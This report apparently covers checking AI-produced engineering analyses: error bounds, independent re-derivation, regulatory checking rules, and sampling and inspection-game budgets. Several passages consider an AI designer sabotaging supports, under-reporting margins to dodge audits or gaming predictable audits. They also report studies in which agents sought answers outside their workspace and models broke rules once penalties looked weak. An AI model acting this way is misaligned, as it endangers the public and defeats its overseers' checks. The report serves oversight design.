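Computing time can also be a problem. Most solvers supply only one of the two solutions, and in Dovelos's tests constructing the other took about as long as solving the original problem. Chamoin and Legoll (2021), in *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations*, note that if a bound takes too much computing, solving the problem again on a finer mesh may take less. The bounds in their review also assume that the mesh matches the part's shape exactly, so they would not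 reveal the effect of a missing fillet.

### Why flow simulations rarely have guarantees

Prager and Synge's triangle works for linear, steady problems in which the exact solution minimises an energy. The Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, are nonlinear because a moving fluid carries its own momentum, which adds a term that multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change in space. In general, their solution doesn't minimise an energy either. In a turbulent flow, small errors also grow quickly, so a bound that allows for the worst growth soon becomes too wide to use.

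Chamoin and Legoll found far fewer error bounds for nonlinear problems than for linear ones. Residual-based error estimates exist for the Navier–Stokes equations, but for nonlinear problems that change over time, most methods cover only the error from the mesh, not from the time steps.

A general guarantee cannot assume that a flow stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further proof for flows with no external force. These results probably make no difference to the air in a cooling duct, but a guarantee would have to show that the particular flow stays smooth.

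The second proof, by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, also shows that a guarantee for one flow is possible. They computed an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one exists close to it. This took new mathematics and heavy use of AI, so it isn't yet a method for checking a fan. For now, an AI designer could supply a guaranteed bound for the heat conduction inside a heat sink, but not for the air flow that cools it.

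### Which check exposes which bias

Wrong loads and material values pass nearly all of these checks. If the designer leaves out the beam's maintenance load, the forces and moments still balance, and the hinged beam has a valid certificate because its midspan moment of 76.5 kNm is below its capacity of 82 kNm. If the designer keeps the load but assumes 275 MPa steel, the calculated capacity rises to 96 kNm, and the full-load moment of 90 kNm passes.

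A reviewer can compare the set-up with the client's documents, and a program can do part of this. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song and Liu (2026) tested AI models on 220 simulation tasks. When the models corrected their files only until the simulation ran, 39 to 40% of all the cases ran but solved the wrong physics. Song and Liu's program reads the equations, boundary conditions, starting conditions and coefficients from the simulation file and lists any differences from the intended ones, but it can check only what somebody has specified.

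For the hand calculation and the strength certificate, the table below assumes that the reviewer takes the supports from the drawings but uses the designer's loads and material values. For the error bound, it assumes that the designer wrote the specification. The last column is the comparison with the client's requirements and drawings.

| Bias | Balances | Hand calculation | Strength certificate | Error bound | Comparison with client's documents |
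|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load too low or missing | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Material strength too high | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hinged ends modelled as clamped | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Support missing from the designer's list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mesh too coarse | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Solver stopped too early | Usually | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
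| High stress left out of the report | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Buckling or fatigue ignored | No | Sometimes | No | No | If the requirements mention it |

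## Must reviewers redo the analysis with other tools and other analysts?

Reviewers need other analysts much more than other tools. If the designer's model omits a load, moving the model into a different program won't add it, but an engineer who starts from the client's requirements has to work out the loads again. Building a new model takes days or weeks, so it matters how independent the second analysis has to be and whether the client can get similar protection with less work.

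### Four ways to redo an analysis

The quickest option is to rerun the supplied files in the same program. If the results differ from those in the report, the report is wrong or describes another model. For Wilke's shelf bracket, the computation takes minutes, and most of the work is comparing numbers. But a rerun can't show that the ends of the 6 m steel beam should be hinged, because it uses the clamped ends specified in the files.

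A reviewer can also transfer the model to another solver. This guards against a bug in the first program or an unnoticed default setting, but these usually affect the result less than the model's set-up does. The four federal models of the Florida bridge used different programs but agreed on the force at the failed joint to within about 2%, whereas the designer's figure was 46% too low. A transfer is more useful if a person does it by hand, because they have to read every support and load. An automatic converter would copy a wrong support without anyone looking at it.

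Independent re-derivation goes further, because other engineers build the model themselves. They take the supports from the joint drawing and the loads from the client and the loading code, and they choose their own mesh. The AI designer may have produced the drawings, but this is a limited problem because the contractor works from the same drawings and will make a joint rigid if they show it as rigid. The requirements, however, must come from the client.

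Wilke's estimate of two to four days to analyse the bracket manually suggests roughly how long it would take to redo the analysis of a small part. For the Florida bridge, the reviewing firm first asked for ten weeks and $110,000, less than 1% of the project's cost of roughly $14 million.

A physical test doesn't depend on any model. If workers load the finished steel beam with 5 kN/m, a quarter of its design load, it should sag by about 9 mm with hinged ends and 2 mm with clamped ends, so the test exposes the wrong supports. It is also safe, because the stress stays far below yield. It would not expose a wrong steel grade, because both grades are equally stiff. To check the grade, a laboratory has to pull a sample of the steel until it yields. Testers would also miss an omitted maintenance load if they took their loads from the designer's list.

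Tests can find errors that good analysts miss. In 2006 Airbus bent the wing of an A380 test aircraft until it broke. The rules required the wing to hold 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, but it broke at about 1.45 times, and Airbus had to strengthen it. But few clients can afford to test a bridge until it breaks, and a single test rarely covers fatigue, corrosion or every wind direction.

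The table compares the four options. The costs are rough estimates for a part like the shelf bracket.

| Bias | Rerun of the supplied files | Same model in another solver | New model by other engineers | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load missing or too low | No | No | Yes | Only if the testers work out the loads themselves |
| Supports too stiff | No | No | Yes | Yes, with the real joints |
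| Material strength too high | No | No | Yes | Only near failure or with a material sample |
| Mesh too coarse | No | Sometimes | Yes, with a mesh study | Usually |
| Misleading or invented results | Yes, from the raw results | Yes, from the raw results | Yes | Usually |
| Rough cost | Minutes of computing | Half a day | Two to four days | A day and a few spare brackets |

### What existing rules require

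Britain has some of the most precise rules on independence. They came about after four large steel bridges failed during construction between November 1969 and November 1971, in Vienna, Milford Haven, Melbourne and Koblenz. The Melbourne collapse alone killed 35 people. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) traces the present procedure to these failures and the Merrison report that followed. The transport ministry decided to keep examining design criteria and methods, but not computations. Instead, it required a certificate that someone independent had checked the design and the computations.

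The procedure, known as CG 300, sorts structures into four categories. In Categories 0 and 1, the checker can be another engineer from the design team. Category 2 requires a separate team, which may belong to the same organisation. In Category 3, the check team must come from a separate organisation. The designer proposes this organisation, and the approval authority must agree to it based on the organisation's experience and competence.

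Category 3 covers complex structures that need sophisticated analysis. It also covers any structure with at least one listed feature, such as a span of more than 50 m, post-tensioned concrete (concrete compressed by tightened steel), an unconventional design, or critical parts that are hard to inspect. The Florida bridge, with its 53 m main span and post-tensioned concrete, would have been in Category 3. A simple road bridge with a 6 m span would normally be in Category 1, so a colleague of the designer could check it.

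CG 300 requires the checker's models and analytical work to be independent of the designer's, and forbids the two sides from exchanging calculation sheets. The two sides can use different methods. The checker also has to confirm that the drawings accurately reflect the calculations. If the two sides can't resolve a disagreement, they must notify the authority immediately, and construction can't start until the authority has accepted the certificates. The authority doesn't review calculations even if the designer submits them, so the independent check may be the only time anyone outside the design team examines them.

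One provision lets the designer and checker consult each other during the work to make sure their results are comparable, which could weaken this independence. A checker who already knows the designer got a utilisation of 0.97 may stop looking for errors once their own model gives a similar value. The checker could avoid this by recording a first result before the two sides talk.

National Highways' *Design Manual for Roads and Bridges index* (2025) listed this edition of CG 300 as current in April 2025. A newer edition had replaced it by April 2026, so anyone planning a check now should use the newer edition.

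An older edition, the Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures* (2002), allowed quality assurance, which documents good management practice, to supplement the technical procedures but not replace them. An AI designer's log can likewise add to those procedures but not take their place.

In Germany, larger or more difficult buildings usually need approval from a checking engineer (*Prüfingenieur*), whom the state recognises personally for their experience and expertise. Checking engineers may not review a project that they or their colleagues helped to design. In many of the 16 states, the building authority appoints the engineer, and a fixed scale determines the fee, which prevents the kind of bargaining that nearly halved the price of the Florida review. In some states, the owner hires the engineer for certain buildings. Checking engineers often run their own comparison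 calculation for a complex structure, but they can check simpler ones by reading the calculations closely.

US nuclear regulation leaves more of the choice to the company. As of 2025, its quality rules, in Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, list three ways to verify a design: a design review, an alternate or simplified calculation, and a suitable test. A company can therefore comply without a second calculation. The verifiers must be people who did not produce the design, but they may work for the same organisation.

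The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also runs its own confirmatory analyses. Its staff or contractors model selected accidents, often with NRC programs such as TRACE, which simulates how water and steam flow through a reactor. The NRC chooses which cases to check this way and doesn't repeat every calculation in an application.

| Rule | Who may check | Who chooses the checker | Is a new calculation required? |
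|---|---|---|---|
| British Category 3 check | A separate organisation | The designer, with the authority's agreement | Yes |
| German checking engineer | A recognised engineer with no part in the design | The building authority in many states | Not always |
| US nuclear quality rules | Anyone who did not produce the design | The company | No, it is one of three options |
| NRC confirmatory analysis | The regulator's staff or contractors | The regulator | Only where the regulator decides to run one |

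There is little sign that anyone had adapted these rules to AI-produced analyses by 2026. No document on highway structures in the April 2025 British index mentions AI in its title. The rules still apply to such analyses because they bind the people and organisations that sign. CG 300, for example, makes the designer and the checker each responsible for the accuracy of the programs they use.

However, all of these rules define independence by who did the work or who employs them. Two British firms could satisfy the wording for Category 3 while using the same AI model, and any tendency it had to assume stiff supports could affect both the design and the check. Japan's second review of calculations, introduced after the Aneha scandal, could have the same weakness if the reviewers used the designer's AI model. A client can deal with this in the contract by requiring both firms to declare which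 AI models they use and for what.

### Do independent analysts make different mistakes?

People who work separately can still make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic experiment on this in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

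Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later traced these failures to their causes. Sometimes several programmers had made the same logical error. In other cases, they had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The researchers concluded that using different programming languages would have made little difference, which is another reason not to expect much from a second solver. In an engineering analysis, the equivalent of a difficult input might be a joint that most engineers would mistake for a hinge.

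The experiment's published counts imply that when one randomly chosen program failed, another failed on the same input only about 2% of the time, so comparing two programs would have revealed about 98% of the failures. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that independent checks don't work, although some people cite it as proof. It does show that small error probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If a designer and a checker each make a dangerous error in one analysis out of 100, nobody can assume that both will do so in only one out of 10,000.

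Redoing the analysis independently should work better against sabotage than against mistakes that both analysts are likely to make. A hard-to-read drawing can lead two honest engineers to the same error. But a saboteur models the ends of a beam as clamped because the beam fails with hinged ends, and an honest engineer who has never seen that model has no particular reason to make the same choice. This advantage disappears if the checker starts from the designer's files or if the same AI model does both jobs.

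### Can another AI system be the second analyst?

An AI checker could build a new model in minutes instead of days, but AI models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from choosing supports, so the figure doesn't apply directly, but it suggests that buying the checker from another company is not enough.

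*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* reports on finite-element programs that AI agents wrote for tasks such as calculating how a thin plate bends. The agents tested their own programs and submitted them when they were satisfied. The researchers then compared the output with that of correct programs and examined all 249 completed submissions that failed.

In 28.5% of these submissions, about 71, the agent's tests contained the same error as its program, so the program passed. More often, the tests covered too few cases (73.1%) or relied on generic consistency checks (70.3%), which a wrong program can also pass. Many submissions had more than one of these problems. The percentages are approximate because AI judges classified the failures, and all three agreed completely on only 104 of the 249.

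The researchers then had a second agent do the testing. The tester had the task description and a compiled copy of the program, which it could run but not read, so it had to work out the right answers from the task description. It reran its tests on each new version. The agent that wrote the program received written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the test files, and only the tester could approve the final version.

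With this arrangement, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 77.1% for Claude Opus 5 working alone. Some of the improvement probably came from better models, since Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which made up the pair, each wrote correct programs more often than Opus 5 when none of them could run code. The researchers did not test either model alone with the same tools, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the separation. Even at 88.8%, about one in nine sets of three attempts would include a failure.

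A model's skill at writing programs was also a poor guide to its skill at checking them. Without being able to run code, Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1% of its attempts, the highest share of the 15 models. But only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% for programs and 82.6% for tests. A client should therefore choose an AI checker by its record at checking, even if another model is better at design.

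An AI checker also needs a technical barrier between it and the original analysis, not just an instruction not to look. In preliminary runs of the study, some agents tried to find the correct programs outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated them. An engineering firm that wants an AI checker to work without seeing the supplied analysis should likewise run it on a system with no access to the designer's files.

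Adding more AI reviewers to the same discussion can make things worse. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 1,120 trials in which teams of agents worked on finite-element tasks in conversations of up to 12 turns. One agent's job was to challenge the results, but it agreed with them 85 to 92% of the time, including when the results were wrong. Redundant reviewers lowered the success rate, partly because the agents agreed too early. In complex tasks, no team managed to verify that the model had the right relation between stress and strain.

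The trials date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may be better at disagreeing. But the reviewers in the trials only commented on somebody else's argument. The tester in the newer coding study had much more to go on, because it ran the program and compared the results with its own expectations. An AI checker should therefore produce its own loads, supports and utilisation before it sees the designer's. An engineer still has to compare the checker's set-up with the drawings and requirements, because two AI systems can agree on the wrong support.

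### The case against redoing everything

The most obvious objection is that redoing every analysis would take too much work. At 22 minutes each, an AI designer could finish 20 brackets in a working day. If redoing each one took an engineer two to four days, one engineer would need 40 to 80 days to redo that day's output. Most of that time would be spent confirming sound designs, and the delay could push clients towards quicker and less careful reviewers, as happened in Japan.

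A second analysis also introduces mistakes of its own. Suppose that the designer's and the checker's models each have a 13% chance of containing an error, the lower of the two rates that researchers found in samples of Japanese building calculations. If the errors are independent and all of them noticeably change the result, exactly one of the two models will be wrong in

2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 23%

of cases. In half of these, the checker made the mistake. Somebody then has to find the error before the project can continue, and may find that the original design was fine all along.

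Sometimes neither side has made a mistake. Suppose the designer gets a utilisation of 0.94 for a bracket and the checker gets 1.06. They assumed different joint stiffnesses, and no document gives the right one. Honest teams can differ by much more than this on difficult problems. After several days of work, the client has two defensible answers and still doesn't know whether the bracket is safe. A third model might agree with one of the results, but it would also rest on a guess about the joint, so the agreement wouldn't show which stiffness is right.

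The two models are still useful if the engineers look for the cause of the difference. They can put the checker's assumptions into the designer's model one at a time. If changing the joint stiffness alone raises the utilisation from 0.94 to 1.05, the joint accounts for nearly all of the difference. They can then test a joint, calculate its stiffness, or require the bracket to pass at the lowest credible stiffness. To avoid arguments, the client should decide before the work starts how large a difference needs an explanation and who makes the final decision. A 5% difference may not matter at a utilisation of 0.60, but it can change the verdict at 0.98.

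A second analysis can also create too much confidence, as the outside firm's certificate probably did in Florida. Checking the most heavily loaded joints would have been more useful there than another model of the whole bridge.

These objections are strongest for large numbers of small parts. They are much weaker for a bridge over a busy road, where a full second analysis adds little to the total cost and a mistake can kill people. They also apply more to some parts of the analysis than to others. The solver's work is easy to repeat on a computer, so an independent engineer's time is best spent on the choices in the set-up.

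### Taking the set-up away from the designer

The client can avoid much of the repeated work by not letting the AI designer choose the set-up. One of the client's engineers sets the loads, supports, material values and failure criterion, and a second engineer derives them independently from the requirements. The AI designer then submits only the geometry, and a program it can't edit builds the mesh, runs the solver and extracts the results. The stent researchers worked in much the same way.

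This removes most opportunities for bias. The designer can't clamp the ends of the beam, leave out the maintenance load or report the average stress, because it doesn't control any of these. The reviewer can also check one set-up for a whole family of parts instead of checking each analysis. If one engineer spends three days on the set-up for a family of 200 brackets and another spends three days deriving it independently, those six days cover every bracket. Redoing each analysis at three days apiece would take 600 days.

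CG 300 already partly separates the two jobs. Before detailed design starts on a structure in Categories 1 to 3, the designer must write an "approval in principle" recording the agreed design criteria. The checker must agree to it before it goes to the authority. If the designer later departs from the document, it becomes invalid until the authority agrees to a revision. The standard form for tunnels also calls for a diagram of the idealised structure to be used in the analysis. For the 6 m beam, such a diagram would show a hinge at each end, so a supplied analysis with clamped ends would contradict a signed document.

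The British procedure still lets the designer propose the criteria, which is a risk if the designer is an AI system, because the system can predict that stiffer supports will help its design before the final utilisation is calculated. An AI system could still draft the set-up, as long as an engineer compares each choice with the requirements and the client approves the result before the design work begins. Using a different AI system for the draft would also reduce the chance that one flawed tendency affects both the set-up and the design.

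A mistake in a fixed set-up affects every design in the family, so independent derivation is most valuable at this stage. The AI designer can also produce shapes that exploit a quirk of the simulation, as happened with the stent. The client therefore needs a fresh model of the final design, or at least of a few designs from a large family.

New shapes can also make an old set-up unsuitable. If the AI designer moves a bolt hole, the support has to move with it. If it replaces a thick arm with a thin one, the arm may buckle at a load that causes little stress, and a program that checks only stress will pass the design. The client's engineers therefore have to write rules that still work when the shape changes. They could specify, for example, that every bolt stops its hole from moving sideways but lets the bracket rotate, and that any arm above a certain slenderness needs a buckling analysis.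 The program should stop and call an engineer when a design falls outside these rules.

A one-off bridge has no family of similar designs over which to spread the cost, and its shape, supports and construction stages develop together. Agreeing on the criteria first still helps, because it prevents the designer from changing them so that the design passes. But other engineers would then have to build a new model of the finished bridge and of each critical construction stage, and do their own check of the forces at the joints.

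## How should a limited checking budget be spent?

A limited budget should go first to the analyses where a wrong result could kill someone, then to quick checks of all the others and full checks of a few of those, chosen at random. A large bridge or process plant may rest on 200 separate analyses, and redoing them all at three days each would take one engineer 600 working days. A client who can pay for only 20 full checks has to choose which analyses get them.

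### What a random sample can find

Suppose that D of N analyses contain sabotage and the reviewer picks n at random. The chance of picking at least one of the D is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that miss every sabotaged analysis. With N = 200, n = 20 and a single sabotaged analysis, the chance is simply 20/200, or 10%. With five it is

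P = 1 − (180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 41%

To catch a sabotaged analysis, a reviewer has to select it for checking and then find the flaw. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes how nuclear inspectors learn to treat these as separate quantities, the selection probability and the identification probability. Multiplying the two gives the chance of catching a single sabotaged analysis. For the identification probability, the table uses 31%, the rate at which Redwood's auditors fully identified a major flaw in a sabotaged record, and 90%, an optimistic guess for a complete rebuild.

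| Chance that a check finds the flaw | One sabotaged analysis | Five sabotaged analyses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 41% |
| 90% | 9% | 38% |
| 31% | 3% | 15% |

If only one of the 200 analyses were bad, the reviewer would have to check 190 to have a 95% chance of picking it. If five were bad, checking 90 would give the same chance of picking at least one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses the same kind of calculation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the agency's approximate formula gives a sample size within three items of the exact one. The IAEA sets a target for the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a bomb. A state that takes a little from each of many containers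 leaves many defects, which a random sample is good at finding. Random sampling is less likely to catch somebody who wants a bridge to fail, because they may need only one bad joint.

A clean sample also cannot rule out flaws. NAPPO, the North American plant-health organisation, tells its inspectors that sampling can show only that a pest is rarer than some level, not that it is absent. If all 20 sampled analyses pass perfect checks, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that no more than 26 of the 200, or 13%, are flawed. Random sampling measures how common flaws are, as NILIM's surveys of Japanese buildings did, but it gives little protection against a single decisive flaw.

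### The dispute over Diablo Canyon

Engineers argued about this in the 1980s over Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. After errors in its earthquake design came to light, the NRC suspended part of the plant's licence and required an independent check. For the rest of the design, the checkers fully verified three systems of Unit 1. Of the errors they found, they identified five that might recur elsewhere and looked for those throughout the plant. They then drew conclusions about the whole unit.

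Apostolakis (1983), in *Direct Testimony of George Apostolakis*, objected that the checkers hadn't noticed that sampling changed the question they were answering. A full check determines whether the design meets the rules, while a sample can only show how probable that is, and nobody had said what rate of undetected errors would be acceptable. The checkers had also picked the three systems by judgement, favouring complex designs because they expected more errors there. But managers may have given the complex work to their best engineers, in which case the unchecked systems would be worse.

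Apostolakis then argued that, for errors outside the five recurring types, either the three checked systems were typical of the plant and similar errors remained in the unchecked systems, or they were not typical and the checkers knew almost nothing about the unchecked systems. The appeal board was not persuaded, and in March 1984 it decided the design-quality issues for Unit 1 in the company's favour, as the NRC chairman told a congressman.

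The dilemma is an objection only to generalising from a hand-picked sample, though it still seems right to methodical reviewers. Apostolakis accepted that checkers should use any information about where errors are likely to be. A reviewer of AI-produced analyses can hand-pick the dangerous ones and draw a random sample from the rest to estimate how good they are.

### Where a wrong answer could kill

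US nuclear inspectors learned from experience to hand-pick the components they check. Their earlier design inspections had found numerous problems, but in some inspections all of them were minor or of very low safety significance, so NRC (2004) directed inspectors to components that matter most to safety and have thin margins. NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) ranks components partly by "risk achievement worth", the factor by which core damage would become more frequent if the component failed, and gives priority to those with a factor of 1.3 or more. Inspectors also consider the margin in the design calculations and the complexity of the design.

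Aviation regulators use a similar method. Under UK CAA's *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, the regulator considers how likely an unnoticed breach of the rules is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on how new and complex the design is and on the design organisation's record. The European regulator's guidance, EASA (2024), sorts the work into four risk classes. The agency's flight-test specialists do nothing in the lowest class, fly a few test points in the next, and fly many in the highest. The agency may still examine any data in any class, so an applicant can't be sure that a low-risk item will go unexamined.

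For a bridge, the reviewer can ask what would happen if an analysis were wrong by half. A model that supplies the forces for 60 joints matters more than the analysis of any one of those joints, even if the model itself has no pass or fail. With 30 full checks, the reviewer might divide the 200 analyses like this:

| Group | Analyses | Full checks | Chance of a check for each analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
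| Failure could kill | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Costly failure, or a thin margin | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All others | 148 | 6 | 4% |

Drawing 30 of the 200 analyses at random would give each a 15% chance of being checked. If a flaw were equally likely to be in any of them, this weighted plan would also pick the flawed analysis 15% of the time. Weighting finds more flaws only if the reviewer is right about where they are, but it does protect people where a flaw would be deadly. If 50 analyses could each hide a deadly flaw, 30 checks are too few, and the client should pay for more or ask for a simpler design.

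The reviewer has to use the drawings to sort the analyses by importance, because an AI designer could describe a critical joint as secondary. Repeated parts also need care, because losing one bracket may be harmless, but the same fault in 50 brackets could bring down a ceiling.

Another weakness of weighting by margin is that the AI designer calculates the margins. A saboteur could report a utilisation of 0.80 instead of 0.97 to avoid attention. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied audits that depended on what a model reported about the factors behind its decisions. A simulated agent that perfectly followed its incentives left factors out, but it became truthful when every report had a minimum chance of being audited. Real language models moved in the same direction, though less strongly. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026)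 found tentative signs of a similar effect while training small models. When an audit targeted every answer above a fixed threshold of suspicion, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below it, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference could be due to chance.

The reviewer should therefore base the margin on their own hand estimate where possible. Like the minimum audit rate, the six checks in the last group of the table give every analysis some chance of being checked.

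### A little checking everywhere

The reviewer also has to decide how deep each check should go. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this as a packing problem. If check k costs c and finds a flaw with probability s, the reviewer wants the set of checks with the highest combined chance,

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

that fits the budget. A good rule of thumb is to start with the checks that have the highest value of −ln(1 − s)/c. The rates below are invented for illustration.

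| Check | Hours | Chance of finding a flaw | −ln(1 − s) per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force balance and hand calculation | 0.5 | 30% | 0.71 |
| Supports, loads and materials against the client's documents | 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| New model by another engineer | 24 | 90% | 0.10 |

Doing both quick checks on all 200 analyses takes 300 hours and has a 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% chance of finding a single flaw. The same time is enough to build about 12 new models, which would have about a 6% chance of finding it. For ordinary mistakes, quick checks of everything are therefore the better use of the time.

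The calculation assumes that the checks miss flaws independently. A saboteur who knows which two quick checks will be run can choose a flaw that passes both, which reduces the 65% to zero but leaves the 6% unchanged. This is the main reason to keep some of the budget for full checks, even though they look like poor value.

### Freezing the work before the draw

A random sample works only if the AI designer can't change the analyses after learning which ones were sampled. Otherwise, the designer will correct those and leave the rest, and the 41% chance of catching one of five falls to zero. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats a predictable audit as equivalent to no audit for an agent that games the system. *Blindfold* (2026) cites a proof by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden that random oversight deters a calculating agent only if the agent can't learn the result of the draw before it acts.

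The timing of the draw matters more than the method. The AI designer first hands over all 200 analyses, and the client's system records a hash of each file. After the hashes are recorded, somebody draws the analyses to check, using dice or a public lottery result rather than a computer the designer can reach. A revised analysis goes back into the pool, since a saboteur could otherwise submit a clean version and replace it after the draw.

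Advance notice does less harm in nuclear inspections than in checks on an AI designer. Under NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), a plant learns at least 90 days ahead which kinds of inspection to expect. But the inspectors look mainly at work from the previous four years, most of which is already done when the notice arrives. An AI designer that takes 22 minutes per analysis could redo 200 analyses in about three days.

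A fixed number of checks creates a further problem when work arrives over several months. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes games in which the inspector has a set number of visits and the other side can count them. If a client has paid for 20 checks and uses the last one on the 150th of 200 analyses, an AI that has kept count can sabotage any of the remaining 50 without risk of a check. Giving each analysis its own 10% chance of a check avoids this, but the number of checks will then vary, usually between 12 and 28, so the client can't know the exact cost in advance.

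### After the first finding

If one of 20 randomly chosen analyses is flawed, a simple estimate is that 5% of the remaining 180, or nine, are flawed too. The reviewer should look for the same flaw in all 180 and then draw a second random sample.

Reviewers have to judge how broadly to define "the same flaw". At Diablo Canyon, the checkers treated wrongly chosen pressures and temperatures as a recurring problem and searched the plant for them. Apostolakis saw no good reason to stop there, because whoever chose the wrong pressure might also have chosen the wrong humidity or stress. Likewise, a reviewer who finds one hinge modelled as a clamp should check every support, not just the other hinges.

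The client should write the escalation rule into the contract, for example that two flaws in 20 lead to a full check. Without such a rule, the client has to decide while the builder is waiting and a full check looks most expensive. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends combining random audits with triggered ones and setting out the steps from closer scrutiny to restrictions and sanctions.

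### When cheating stops paying

The discussion so far has treated the number of sabotaged analyses as fixed. Game theorists instead ask how much inspection is needed to deter the other side from cheating. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work, much of which concerns nuclear safeguards. For example, *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) uses such a game to divide a limited inspection budget within and between nuclear sites.

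In the simplest version, a cheat gains G if nobody catches it and loses L if somebody does. If the reviewer inspects a share p of the analyses and an inspection finds the flaw with probability q, the average result of cheating is

(1 − pq)G − pqL

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

p > G / (q(G + L))

| Loss if caught | q = 90% | q = 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the gain | 11% | 32% |
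| Equal to the gain | 56% | Impossible (161%) |

Inspecting 20 of 200 analyses is almost enough when the checks are good and the loss is heavy, but inspecting all 200 is not enough when the checks are poor and the loss is light.

False alarms make deterrence harder, because an honest designer also risks punishment. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games that include both false alarms and missed violations. If a false alarm has probability a and the honest designer loses L when it happens, the condition becomes p > G/(qG + (q − a)L). Redwood's auditors flagged 55% of the sabotaged records and 35% of the honest ones. If the loss is nine times the gain, false alarms at that rate raise the necessary inspection rate from 18% to 43%.

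In the version of the game that *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) analyses, a harsher penalty paradoxically leads to fewer inspections rather than less cheating. The amount of cheating in equilibrium depends only on what inspections cost the inspector and what the inspector gains from catching a cheat, and an inspector who expects little cheating inspects less. The inspector can avoid this by committing to an inspection rate in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. A client can do this by writing the rate into the contract and keeping to it even after a long run of clean results, when there will be pressure to cut it.

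### Does deterrence mean anything for an AI?

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the official aim of nuclear safeguards, which includes deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". A state or an architect has something to lose if caught. For an AI designer, G might be a finished task and L might be replacement or retraining, but the formula applies only if the system weighs these when it chooses a support.

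Some models do respond to penalties, though not always in the intended direction. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, only five did. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. These two models seem to have treated the weak penalty as the price of breaking the rule.

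The result may not apply to AI engineering designers, because the task was buying toner and ten of the 12 models were ones that anyone can download. But it conflicts with the advice from game theory to announce the inspection rate. A client could resolve this conflict by putting the rate in its contract with the company that runs the AI designer and giving the AI only the requirement.

Models can also recognise a threat without giving in to it. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents working as auditors received a hint from a finance chief about their future employment. Those running on closed models almost always called it a threat and usually reported it, as auditing standards require. This suggests they were following learned professional rules rather than protecting a job.

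Penalties during training change a model even if the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it. Wang and colleagues kept the average fine constant and varied how often they audited. With rare audits and large fines, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% with no audits. With audits ten times as frequent and fines a tenth as large, the figure rose to 71.4%. In the simple game, rare heavy penalties work as well as frequent light ones. They did not in this experiment, so the formula is a poor guide for developers. However, the models were small and answered ordinary questions.

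If the risk of being caught doesn't deter the AI designer, a small random check will leave most of the sabotage in place. Suppose that five of 200 analyses contain sabotage and the reviewer checks 20 at random, finding 90% of the flaws in them. On average, about 4.5 of the five remain. If any finding leads to a full check of all 200, the average falls only to about 3.3, because the first sample usually finds nothing. Protecting the public from such a designer therefore requires checking every analysis in which a flaw would be dangerous.

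Penalties can still deter the companies that sell or use the AI designer, because they remain liable for its work.

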